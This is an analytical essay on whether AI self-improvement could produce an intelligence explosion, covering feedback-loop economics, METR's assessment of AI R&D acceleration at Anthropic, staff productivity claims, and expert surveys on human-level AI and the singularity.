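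The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looked at spending and found that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of progress has cost more than the one before, according to a summary by Noahpinion, the economics blog that published Naam's posts. From their economic model of self-improvement, they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Ideas getting harder to find means that β is above zero, which almost everyone in the debate accepts. But whether self-improvement would accelerate depends on the size of β relative to φλ, so a β above zero doesn't settle the question, as the semiconductor figures show.

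METR, where Cunningham works, has since estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. But critics cited in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* point out that the company's spending on computing power is growing even faster. A self-sustaining loop would have to accelerate without that extra spending.

### Patel's case for an explosion

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at AI research as it has at mathematics. In 2023, language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Three years later, OpenAI reported that its AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which Patel says took 88 hours. In the passage Noahpinion quotes, he argues that AI goes from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years in any field where it can check its answers and practise thousands of times. He thinks AI research is such a field,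 and that it rewards persistence and wide knowledge in the same way as mathematics.

Patel also calculates how much more work AI systems would then do than people. They already work about ten times as fast, and they can work all 168 hours of the week instead of 40. Together these give 42 times as much work, which he rounds up to roughly 50.

The comparison with mathematics is weakest on how much computing power it takes to check a result. A computer can check a formal proof with little computing, but a researcher may have to train a large model to find out whether a new design works in the largest models. Automated researchers who worked 50 times as fast would soon be limited by how long their experiments take. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes little computing, such as in making existing models run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

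Still, Patel points out an effect that the condition for acceleration leaves out. Replacing human researchers with much faster machines would increase research effort all at once, whether progress then sped up or slowed down. If effort rises 50-fold and λ is 0.5, progress immediately becomes about seven times as fast. If λ − β is −0.1, each doubling of A then slows progress slightly, but A doubles 28 times before progress returns to its old pace, and nearly six of those doublings come in the first year. At −0.4, A doubles only seven times before progress returns to its old pace, but almost four of those doublings still come in the first year.

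A loop too weak to sustain itself could therefore still produce an enormous burst of progress. Sceptics who show that the loop strength is below 1 have ruled out a runaway process, but not a sudden change. In the milder case, capability would rise more than a hundred-million-fold before the burst ended, if no physical limit intervened. An outside observer might well call this an intelligence explosion, although progress would keep slowing after the initial jump.

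Even runaway self-improvement might not lead to the Singularity, because gains in the abilities that drive it might not carry over to other abilities, a problem Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in the narrow abilities that improve algorithms than in the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy, although a narrow system could also discover a method that makes AI better at everything.

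### Loops through money and chips

So far computing power has been fixed or has come from outside the loop. But better AI also brings in revenue, which its developers can spend on more chips, and it may help to design and manufacture those chips. In the model, this raises φ. If A makes researchers proportionately better and the revenue from it pays for proportionately more researchers and computers, R rises with the square of A, and progress accelerates if 2λ is greater than β.

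The main objection to Thorstad from one reader of Harris's summary was that standard economic models predict hyperbolic growth even when ideas get much harder to find, provided that AI can do most useful work and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. Another commenter replied that this concerns the economy, not machine intelligence, and that a jump to a higher growth rate differs from a growth rate that keeps rising. The distinction is fair, but economic growth and machine intelligence are connected, because a richer economy can afford more AI research.

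Davidson and three co-authors worked out in 2026 how to combine such loops. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues present, the strengths of the loops through algorithms, training data and computing power must add up to more than 1 for progress to accelerate. So a loop through algorithms with a strength of 0.56, too weak to produce acceleration by itself, could still be part of an accelerating system.

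These wider loops would be slower, because they require new factories and power stations and depend on people outside the AI industry. In the United States, for example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Spending on AI also can't grow faster than the economy forever, so unless economic growth speeds up, AI companies will eventually run out of money to raise.

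Forethought judges that a feedback loop in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production together is very likely to accelerate eventually. This is the most favourable of these estimates, and it has no deadline. But it applies only after AI has fully automated the work, and "very likely" is one band below "almost certain" on the American intelligence scale.

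## What has been measured of AI improving AI

Whether AI's feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself depends on what happens inside AI companies, and outsiders have mostly had to rely on the companies' own accounts. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, examine its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to and that AI accounts for most of the increase.

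The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed records of benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use to find out whether progress had sped up, how much of the speed-up came from AI, and whether anything would soon hold it back. They could compare Anthropic with its own past and with other companies, but not with a version of Anthropic whose researchers worked without AI.

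METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The more serious limit is that Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR as saying it submitted about 100 pages and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR says its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it.

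### Twice as fast on well-specified tasks

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the benchmark index that Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate the strength of the loop. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. Other people and methods give different answers.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
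| METR's alternative choices of method and data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Toby Ord's reading of Anthropic's scores | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement from all its evidence | about 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's main figure is higher than the one in the Haiku system card because METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Three of these finished training between July and October. Nobody outside Anthropic can test them, so the strongest part of the trend is the hardest to check.

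The philosopher Toby Ord disputes the slope. According to the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he objects that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, the pace has risen only about 1.4-fold. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had let it publish. That is a fair defence of METR's judgement, but readers can't check the unpublished evidence. An independent check of public data by the economist Karthik Tadepalli is more useful. He expected to cast doubt on the result, but says he came away convinced.

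METR offers two explanations for the lower figure it gets from all developers' models. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may be less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models are. Catching up would make the doubling less impressive, since it is easier to move fast when others have shown what works. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any speedup measured against that period look larger.

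Another weakness of the index is that it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on more and more of these tasks, and nobody knows whether messier work has sped up as much. The index could err in either direction. 80,000 Hours reports METR's observation that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have hardly accelerated, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

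Anthropic committed in its safety policy to having specific protections in place by the time AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the company wrote about this speed-up in the public and private versions of its August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that it had plausibly passed 2 overall. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

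The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 still reported no sustained doubling. According to thezvi, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic has since told investors, in a filing for its stock-market debut, that it has crossed its own threshold. Anthropic based this partly on unfinished models.

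The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so the argument over the exact date hardly matters to the prediction. A company could also pass this threshold with people leading every project, because the threshold measures only the speed of the work.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI has added 0.8 times the old pace, and without AI the company would be working at about 1.2 times its old speed. If the true speed-up is only 1.3-fold, AI has added 0.24 times the old pace, and if it is threefold, 1.6 times. METR says the 80 percent is substantially uncertain, so the range should be wider than 0.24 to 1.6.

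METR reached this figure partly by elimination. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more compute to train its models every year, but it was already doing that before October 2025. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped start the acceleration. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but it doubts that those causes can explain why the faster pace has lasted.

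The timing also fits, because progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. One researcher told METR that Anthropic had found very promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. But many other things changed at Anthropic that autumn, so the timing alone is weak evidence. The rest of the case for 80 percent is mostly in the redacted pages.

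What METR ruled out also covers only the computing power used for training. It doesn't cover the computing power used to run thousands of copies of Claude as research assistants, or to run the experiments they set up. If part of Anthropic's speed-up came from paying for more of these assistants, METR would rightly attribute that part to AI, but the money would still have come from outside the loop of AI improving AI.

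Even so, the weakest of the four claims, that AI assists AI research, is no longer only a forecast. Benchmarks, interviews and the companies' own records all support it, and Ord's lower figure still implies a substantial acceleration. The size of AI's contribution remains in dispute.

### Why twelvefold productivity counts for little

Anthropic's staff give a much higher figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, they had given half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. If these answers were accurate measures of research, an intelligence explosion would look close.

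METR regards the results as very weak evidence. They came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. According to Infobae, METR discounts them because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company.

The first problem affects more careful surveys too. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In its own survey of AI use, METR (2026) said the most severe problem was that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately. The error can be large. In a randomised trial in 2025, sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They expected the tools to make them faster, but the tasks took 19 percent longer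 with them. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19 percent is out of date, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

Counting what people produce avoids relying on their opinions, but it can overstate how much AI helps. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said that this almost certainly overstated the true gain. A July note by METR (2026) lists possible reasons. For example, AI may write more lines than a person would to do the same job, or researchers may produce code that adds nothing to their research because they enjoy making it.

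They may also produce a lot of code of little value. METR considers the possibility that AI makes people more than 20 times as fast at writing code that nobody would have bothered to write before, and that is worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as ordinary code. Suppose a researcher who used to write 100 useful lines a day now also writes 1,900 of the less valuable lines. The amount of code has grown 20-fold, but its value has grown only about twofold if the extra lines are worth 5 percent as much as ordinary ones, and nearly fivefold if they are worth 20 percent.

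The second problem would remain even if every employee answered perfectly. In the Jones model, suppose research effort is the square root of researchers' productivity times computing power, and the exponent on research effort, λ, is 0.5. If staff become 12 times as productive with the same number of chips, research effort rises about 3.5-fold and progress becomes about 1.9 times as fast. These values are only an example, but they show that a true 12-fold gain for each researcher could be consistent with METR's figure of a doubling for the company. The METR note makes a similar point about Mythos, an earlier AI model. Anthropic's claim that Mythos sped up its overall research and development by "well short of" a factor of 2 was consistent with a larger gain for individual researchers.

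Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a better survey would question employees who understand exactly what the different kinds of speed-up mean and have thought about forecasting AI, even though they wouldn't be a representative sample. That would deal with careless answers but do less to correct for optimism, since people at an AI company who think a lot about AI forecasting may already expect rapid progress.

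### What AI does without people

AI research counts as autonomous self-improvement only if AI does the work itself, however fast it goes. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly sped up research by assisting people. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI working entirely on its own can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. In October 2026, the company with the best-documented speed-up had not reached autonomous self-improvement.

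Anthropic's automation index seems to show AI doing more than this. In September the company said that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. 80,000 Hours describes this as work that Claude does from start to finish, though under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which is a reason for caution. The index and METR's finding can both be right, because that 26 percent may not include the parts of the work that matter most.

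If the index measures shares of the time the work used to take, it also limits how much of the doubling can come from work that Claude leads. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and gave no help with the rest, the remaining 74 percent would take as long as before, and research would be about 1.35 times as fast. Any further speedup would have to come from Claude helping people with the work they still lead, which agrees with what the staff told METR.

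The index has risen steeply. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of it, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. Readers will soon be able to check this forecast. It is weakest on the final step towards full automation, because people tend to automate the easiest tasks first, and choosing which large training run to pay for may be much harder to automate than writing its code.

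OpenAI has published less for outsiders to examine. In September it said that by its own measurements it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Such a system is still an assistant, so this too supports the first claim. OpenAI's next goal, which is closer to the second claim, is to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and AI safety by March 2028. The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress". The target is evidence of what OpenAI is trying to do, and perhaps of what its staff believe, but it isn't a measurement.

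### A faster pace and a self-sustaining one

A doubled pace could lead to very different futures. Suppose a company used to gain 20 index points every 24 months and has just gained 20 in 12 months with AI's help. Suppose also that its staff, chips and budget stay fixed from then on, so any further change in pace comes from the AI. The table shows how many months each 20 points would take.

| What happens to the speed-up | First 20 points | Second | Third | Fourth |
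|---|---|---|---|---|
| It sustains itself (each step takes a quarter less time) | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| It stays the same | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| It fades (each step takes a third more time) | 12 | 16 | 21.3 | 28.4 |

At the end of the first year, all three companies would show the same doubling. The company in the bottom row would stay ahead of its old pace for another three years, then fall behind it. METR has about a year of faster progress to study, so its data cover little more than the first column.

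If the speed-up kept climbing, according to 80,000 Hours, two years of progress would fit into six months, then three months, then six weeks. This is a faster version of the top row. METR thinks the speed-up may be increasing and can't rule out much faster progress within six months. But 80,000 Hours' sequence follows only if the loop sustains itself, and a single doubling doesn't establish that.

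Anthropic also added staff and chips. If both keep growing, progress can hold steady or speed up even with a fading loop. So a doubling of observed progress doesn't refute Naam's estimate that the loop was far too weak to sustain itself, though it does make it harder to believe that AI helps researchers very little. But if AI had tripled Anthropic's research effort, and the other figures in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation stayed the same, the strength of the loop would still be only about 0.45, less than half of what it needs to sustain itself.

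METR's search for bottlenecks bears most directly on the third claim, the intelligence explosion. Its staff found no sign that a shortage of data, computing power for training and experiments, or ideas for better algorithms would stop progress in the next twelve months, and they concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. However, their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more, and they said they weren't confident in it. Twelve months is also a short period for judging this claim, because progress could continue freely through 2027 and still level off before AI was far more capable than any human.

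People close to the research treat the explosion as an open question. In a September paper, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others called it uncertain. METR's later report is a good reason to take the possibility more seriously, and several forecasters changed their estimates because of it, but it doesn't measure what happens once people stop leading the work. It is even less relevant to the fourth claim, a break in human history.

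A better test would measure how much each new model adds to research when nothing else changes. A company could give similar teams the same number of people and chips, randomly assign each team this year's or last year's model, and compare how much each team improves the efficiency of its algorithms. That would replace the staff's guesses with a measurement of the gain from each index point. Repeating the test with every new model could show whether the gain was growing fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of the research.

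Without such an experiment, the next best evidence is several more years of progress, minus what extra staff and computing power would have achieved anyway. That computing power includes the chips that run AI assistants as well as those that train new models. To test for autonomous self-improvement, evaluators would also need to establish whether people or AI systems proposed each important advance in training, chose the experiments and decided to adopt it.

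Anthropic already has some of the necessary records. METR lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the things it saw but couldn't describe. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, the data that could best show whether the loop sustains itself are also the most dangerous to publish. He promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis.

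## What AI researchers say when they are asked

Outsiders can't see most of the evidence inside AI companies, so many writers rely on what researchers believe. The introduction to Naam's sceptical essay, which Noahpinion published in September 2026, described a "widespread belief" among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and AI safety people that self-improving AI will take off quickly and create a Singularity. If researchers share that belief, surveys should show it.

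AI researchers could agree about the singularity in three senses. Most might think it is possible, most might give it better than even odds by some date, or most might be nearly certain of it. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 10 percent chance would be part of a consensus only in the first sense. The event they have in mind also matters. Surveys have mostly covered human-level AI, less often an intelligence explosion, and hardly ever a break in human history.

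### Who answered

In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of conferences on human-level AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in AI. They invited 549 people, and 170 replied. About 65 percent of those from the human-level AI conferences responded, compared with 10 percent of the Greek researchers, so the people keenest on the subject had the most influence on the result. Müller and Bostrom asked by what year there would be a 50 percent chance, and by what year a 90 percent chance, that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2040 and 2075.

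The research project AI Impacts has run a larger series of surveys since 2016. It asks researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks in what year machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

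| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance for all tasks (HLMI) | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 (most jobs only) | not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

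AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its latest survey and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and some of the replies came from people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) had already argued that researchers who see little to worry about may never have opened the 2023 survey. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is some reassurance about who replied, but nobody can compare their opinions with those of the people who didn't.

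The sample may also be biased in the other direction. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their researchers publish less and less at the venues it samples. Those researchers see the most capable systems first. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, so they can't reflect anything that happened in 2026.

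### One survey, several dates

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave machines a 50 percent chance of doing every task better than people by 2047, and the same chance of doing every occupation better by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better should also do every job better, yet the two dates are 69 years apart. The gap was even larger in 2022, and in 2024 it was still 56 years.

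In an earlier version of the 2023 paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest several explanations. Respondents had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expected to be among the last to go, before they answered the question about all occupations. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some respondents may have pictured physical work only when the question was about jobs, or given the date when employers would use the machines, although the instructions were to consider only what was feasible. The paper doesn't settle which explanation is right. Thezvi's commentary in *AI Impacts Survey* has the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

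Even the date for all tasks combines two different results. Half the respondents were given a probability, such as 50 percent, and estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. The other half were given a number of years, such as 20, and estimated the probability that HLMI would be feasible by then. Both groups had the same definition of HLMI, but the first method put the 50 percent point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues didn't know which method was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally.

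A journalist could therefore take 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116 from the same survey and report it as the year when researchers expect machines to outdo people. Such large differences suggest that many respondents had no settled forecast before the survey. That is a reason to distrust precise dates, but less reason to doubt that most of them expect human-level machines at some point.

Wording doesn't always matter this much. AI Impacts also asked about the chance of human extinction, or an outcome about as bad, in four different ways. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, criticised this part of the survey. AI Impacts defends it in its *FAQ* by pointing out that the median answer was 5 percent for three of the 2023 versions and 10 percent for the other.

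### Assumptions behind the dates

In dating HLMI, respondents also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This excludes many of the events that Chalmers called defeaters, such as a world war that ended research. The instruction to think about feasibility excludes another kind of defeater, in which people know how to build the machines but choose not to. The survey therefore estimates when people could build HLMI if science continued, rather than when they will build it.

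Suppose a researcher thinks high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is 90 percent likely to be feasible by 2100 if science continues, and sees a 15 percent chance of a disruption that would prevent it for the rest of the century. The researcher's overall probability is then 0.85 × 0.9, or about 77 percent, though a headline that leaves out the condition would give it as 90 percent.

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. To combine the answers, AI Impacts also assumes that each person's probabilities follow a smooth curve called a gamma distribution, which matters a great deal for claims without a deadline. It fits a curve to each person's three points and then averages the curves, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The 50 percent date is where the average curve crosses 50 percent.

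A gamma distribution always approaches 100 percent eventually. A sceptic might give HLMI a 10 percent chance within 10 years, 20 percent within 20 years and 30 percent within 50 years, while privately thinking there is a 60 percent chance that it never happens. The fitted curve may pass close to those three points, but it then keeps rising towards 100 percent. Fitting such a curve is a reasonable way to estimate a date in the next few decades. But the curve is not evidence that researchers think HLMI is certain eventually, because it would approach 100 percent whatever they thought.

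Müller and Bostrom let respondents answer "never". About 4 percent said the probability of machines that can do most jobs would never reach 50 percent, and about 17 percent said it would never reach 90 percent. Most of the rest named a year by which it would reach 90 percent. This is the best survey evidence for something close to eventual certainty, but it is about machines that can do most jobs, not the Singularity. Respondents also had to assume that science continues, and the sample was small and included many enthusiasts.

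### The intelligence explosion

The questions closest to Good's prediction come after those about HLMI. AI Impacts presented respondents with a two-step argument. If AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. This feedback loop could then make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Respondents estimated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". AI Impacts also asked two questions about what would happen within 2 and 30 years of HLMI.

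| Question | Median, 2016 | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the argument for an intelligence explosion broadly correct? | about even | about even | about even |
| Will global technological progress be dramatically faster within 2 years of HLMI? | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Will it be dramatically faster within 30 years? | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Will AI be vastly better than people at every profession within 2 years of HLMI? | 10% | 10% | 10% |
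| Will it be vastly better within 30 years? | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The median answer in each of these years was "about even," which meant a probability of 41 to 60 percent. So a majority never put the argument's chance of being right above 60 percent, and near-certainty requires 95 percent. The argument is also only that the loop "could" make progress ten times as fast, so someone could agree with it completely and still think that an explosion probably won't happen.

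The 80 percent figure is weaker support than it looks, because a speed-up that takes 30 years is not the rapid feedback loop in the argument. It could come from machines doing more and more of the world's research while each improvement got harder to find. The last row is better evidence that researchers expect superintelligence. Its median of 60 percent means that at least half the respondents thought AI would probably be vastly better than people within 30 years of HLMI. When Müller and Bostrom asked a similar question about most professions, the median was 75 percent.

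Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant didn't expect an intelligence explosion but thought there was a substantial chance of one. This conclusion fits the data well, and it is much weaker than the widespread belief described in Noahpinion's introduction.

The medians also hardly changed between 2016 and 2023. Four of the five in the table stayed the same, and the last rose from 50 to 60 percent. Over the same seven years of progress, which included the release of ChatGPT, the 50 percent date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, so researchers changed their minds much more about when human-level machines would arrive than about what would follow.

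*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. They agreed that recursive self-improvement was possible, and 20 of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to develop gradually from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but they disagreed about what would follow and when. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. If this difference holds across the field, a survey that includes too few company researchers will understate how many people in the field expect explosive growth. But company researchers' views may also have been influenced by colleagues or by a financial interest in rapid progress.

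In a more recent poll, conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers directly about recursive self-improvement, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 26 percent said it already existed, 21 percent expected it within two years and 35 percent expected it in 3 to 25 years. Three people, or 2.9 percent, said it would never happen.

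Those answers show wide agreement that self-improvement is possible, but the definition was loose. It covered a system that helps build a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human help. That could explain why a quarter of the respondents thought it had already happened, even though METR was finding that AI at Anthropic mainly assisted people. The respondents also chose a period without saying how sure they were, so someone who ticked "within two years" may have been 95 percent confident or may have thought it only the most likely of several options.

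### What a median hides

The median is 5 percent both when five researchers all give an event a 5 percent chance and when they give it 0, 1, 5, 40 and 70 percent. In the second case they disagree, since one rules the event out and another thinks it likely.

AI researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In 2023, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Saying that researchers put the risk at 5 percent is therefore misleading, because it reports the median without the spread.

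Averaging can hide disagreement too. If half of a group were sure that HLMI would arrive by 2035 and the other half were sure it never would, the group's average probability would be 50 percent for 2035 and every later year, although nobody in the group gave that figure. The real respondents were less neatly divided, but Grace and colleagues found a wide range of predictions for HLMI in both 2022 and 2023. The uncertainty band around the average was narrower in 2023 because almost four times as many people responded, which made the estimate of the average more precise. Grace and colleagues warn readers not to mistake this for growing agreement.

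Researchers may not realise how much their forecasts differ. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. Only 10 percent said "a lot", and 44 percent said "not much".

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts was similarly divided on a narrower question in 2025. The quarter most optimistic about progress gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30 percent (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

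### A forecast of what experts will say

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record of predicting events.

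The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Someone who holds both median views gives AGI by 2050 a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, so the medians don't support the summary "experts expect AGI by 2050". At least half the experts gave AGI this century a probability of 80 percent or less, which means they were not nearly certain of it even with more than seventy years to wait.

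The experts were also predicting what most panelists would say, which could differ from whether AGI had arrived if people dispute whether a system counts as AGI. In the Cybernews poll, 22 percent of researchers said AGI already existed and 4 percent said nobody could ever build it.

The institute had once made a mistake of this kind in its own report. It had asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 percent, and the report presented this as a 23 percent chance that the scenario would happen. But a forecaster who was sure that rapid progress wouldn't happen could still expect a fifth of the panel to say in 2030 that it had. Wladawsky-Berger repeated the figure as a probability. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute restored the original wording after criticism.

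### Alarm and expectation

News reports often present researchers' worries as predictions. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is a view about policy, and it doesn't show how likely they think an intelligence explosion is. A researcher who gives one a 10 percent chance might want to slow down because 10 percent is too high, while another who thinks it certain might want to get there sooner. The answers on policy also vary between surveys. When AI Impacts asked respondents in 2024 which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster one and 34 percent a slower one, according to Portfolio.

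The people quoted most often are also the most alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, as saying that the intelligence explosion will apparently happen in 2027 "after all". But the article adds that many premises of such arguments are still "hotly contested". It also reports that even within the AI safety community, most people think the extreme risks are not inevitable and are more likely a few years away than a few months.

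Collections of interviews can have the same problem. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Among them, Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about 50 percent, and Neel Nanda put it at 10 percent or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* explains that Palisade found people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams were over-represented, as Palisade acknowledges. Such interviews show what some well-informed people think, but not how many others agree.

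### Which consensus exists

Most researchers seem to think that human-level AI and recursive self-improvement are possible. Almost nobody in the Cybernews poll said "never" to either, and the 25 interviewees agreed about self-improvement even though they disagreed about much else. The samples are small, but the results are so one-sided that a moderate bias wouldn't reverse them.

There is also good evidence that most researchers give human-level AI better than even odds by some date. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median probability of 80 percent to AGI before 2100, and answers to the tasks question in AI Impacts' surveys point to the middle of the century. Answers to the occupations question point to much later dates, so the evidence does not support naming a decade. The evidence that researchers expect an intelligence explosion is weaker. The median respondent thought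 the argument for one about as likely to be right as wrong, and gave superintelligence a 60 percent chance within 30 years only on the assumption that HLMI had already arrived. Someone who thought HLMI 80 percent likely and agreed with that 60 percent would put the probability of both at 48 percent.

The surveys don't show a consensus that an intelligence explosion is nearly certain, and the answers from 2016 to 2023 contradict the claim that there is one. They provide less evidence about how likely researchers think human-level AI is with no deadline. A researcher who puts the chance at 80 percent by 2100 might put it at 97 percent eventually, and Müller and Bostrom's results suggest that many would say at least 90 percent if science continued. None of these surveys measures how likely researchers think it is that AI will ever improve itself without people, or that this will cause a break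 in human history.

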